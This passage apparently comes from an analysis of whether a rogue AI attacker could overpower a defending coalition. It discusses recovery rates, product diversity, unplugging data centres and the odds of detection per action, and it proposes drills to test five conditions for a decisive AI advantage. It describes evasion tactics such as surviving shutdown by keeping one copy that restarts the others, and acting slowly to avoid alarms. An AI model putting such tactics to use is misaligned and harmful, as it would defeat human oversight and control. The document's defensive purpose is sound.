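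Being able to attack on a large scale also doesn't guarantee a win. Just Security's example of a campaign with strategic impact is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people. The United States couldn't get those secrets back, but in most respects it could defend itself as well as before. The recent studies show that damaging attacks are becoming easier, but not that any one of them would be decisive.

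### What the defenders can fall back on

A coalition can usually rebuild after an initial defeat. Defenders limit the damage beforehand by keeping backups, paper ballots and ways to run machines by hand. Whether rebuilding is enough depends on how quickly the attacker spreads. Suppose it holds 10,000 machines and the defenders clean 10 percent of them each day. If it takes over new machines at 8 percent a day, it will have about 5,500 after a month. At 12 percent, it will have about 18,000. Cleaning only slightly faster might therefore let the defenders recover, even if they started late. But rebuilding can't recover a stolen secret or bring back people who died in a blackout. Lohn warns that AI may make it harder to fall back on manual operation, because staff who rely on AI could forget how to work without it, and a self-driving car without a steering wheel can't be driven by hand.

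Diversity in the products that coalition members use keeps a single attack from reaching all of them. If the attacker has to control 60 percent of the coalition's computers to win, and no product runs on more than 25 percent of them, it needs at least three different methods of attack. Its copies could look for all three at once, so diversity may not slow it down much, but each additional method gives somebody another chance to notice the attack. Lohn points out that AI could reduce diversity if one model writes a large share of the world's code and repeats the same mistakes. Developers could also ask the model to vary its designs, which would be much harder to arrange among human programmers.

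People also control the buildings, power supplies and chips that an AI needs to run. An intruder inside a hospital's network has to use the hospital's own computers or send data to machines elsewhere, and either may reveal it. Lohn notes that defenders can cut off the systems it has reached, if necessary by unplugging them. But they need to know which ones. If copies are running in 20 data centres and the owners shut down 19, the copy in the last one can restart the rest. The coalition would therefore need the consent of all 20 owners, some of them in countries that might not believe the warning. Physical control would also be worth less if the attacker had taken over robots or factories, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency.

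The attacker may have to stay hidden until it is strong enough to survive a response. Suppose each of its actions has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an alarm, and every alarm leads to its removal. After 693 actions, it is more likely than not to have been caught, but Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. A cautious attacker could wait longer between actions, but this would give the defenders more time to install fixes and prepare. If most alarms, like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, don't lead to removal, the need to hide limits the attacker much less. With only one alarm in 20 leading to removal, it could take about 13,900 actions before reaching the same odds of being caught.

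### When the lead would be decisive

An attacker's lower coordination costs would give it a decisive advantage if all of the following were true. Each could be tested, at least roughly.

1. **The attacker can gain something that the coalition can't take back.** For any gain that someone proposes, the coalition could simulate the loss and ask its engineers to recover, using only the backups, spare parts and staff they really have. If they succeed before the loss becomes fatal, the lead is costly but not decisive.

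2. **The attacker can secure that gain before the coalition stops it.** A team using the best available AI could time the attack on a copy of the members' systems. The members would separately time their response in an unannounced weekend drill, from the first alarm until the last machine is off, with real lawyers and officials giving the approvals. If even the slowest responses finish before the fastest attacks, the condition fails.

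3. **A single owner would have been fast enough.** The members could repeat the drill with the same alarms and staff but with every agreement already signed. If they are still too late, the attacker might win, but not because the defence was divided.

4. **The members that are left can't win on their own.** Organizers could work out how many members depend on the product the attack exploits, remove them from the exercise and see whether the others can still contain it. They should also test whether the remaining members can join forces, since in Lanchester's model two survivors were enough to defeat an attacker that could have beaten all three separately.

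5. **The attacker can survive discovery, or avoid it until it no longer needs to hide.** The coalition could plant harmless test intruders in its members' networks and count how many of their actions lead to removal, leaving out alarms that staff dismiss. It could also compare how fast a simulated attacker takes over machines with how fast the members can clean them.

A coalition that passed these tests with this year's models might fail with next year's, so its members would have to repeat the tests whenever a much more capable model appeared. The tests would also have to include the hospitals and small suppliers that an attacker would probably target first, not only the large technology companies that can most easily afford to take part.
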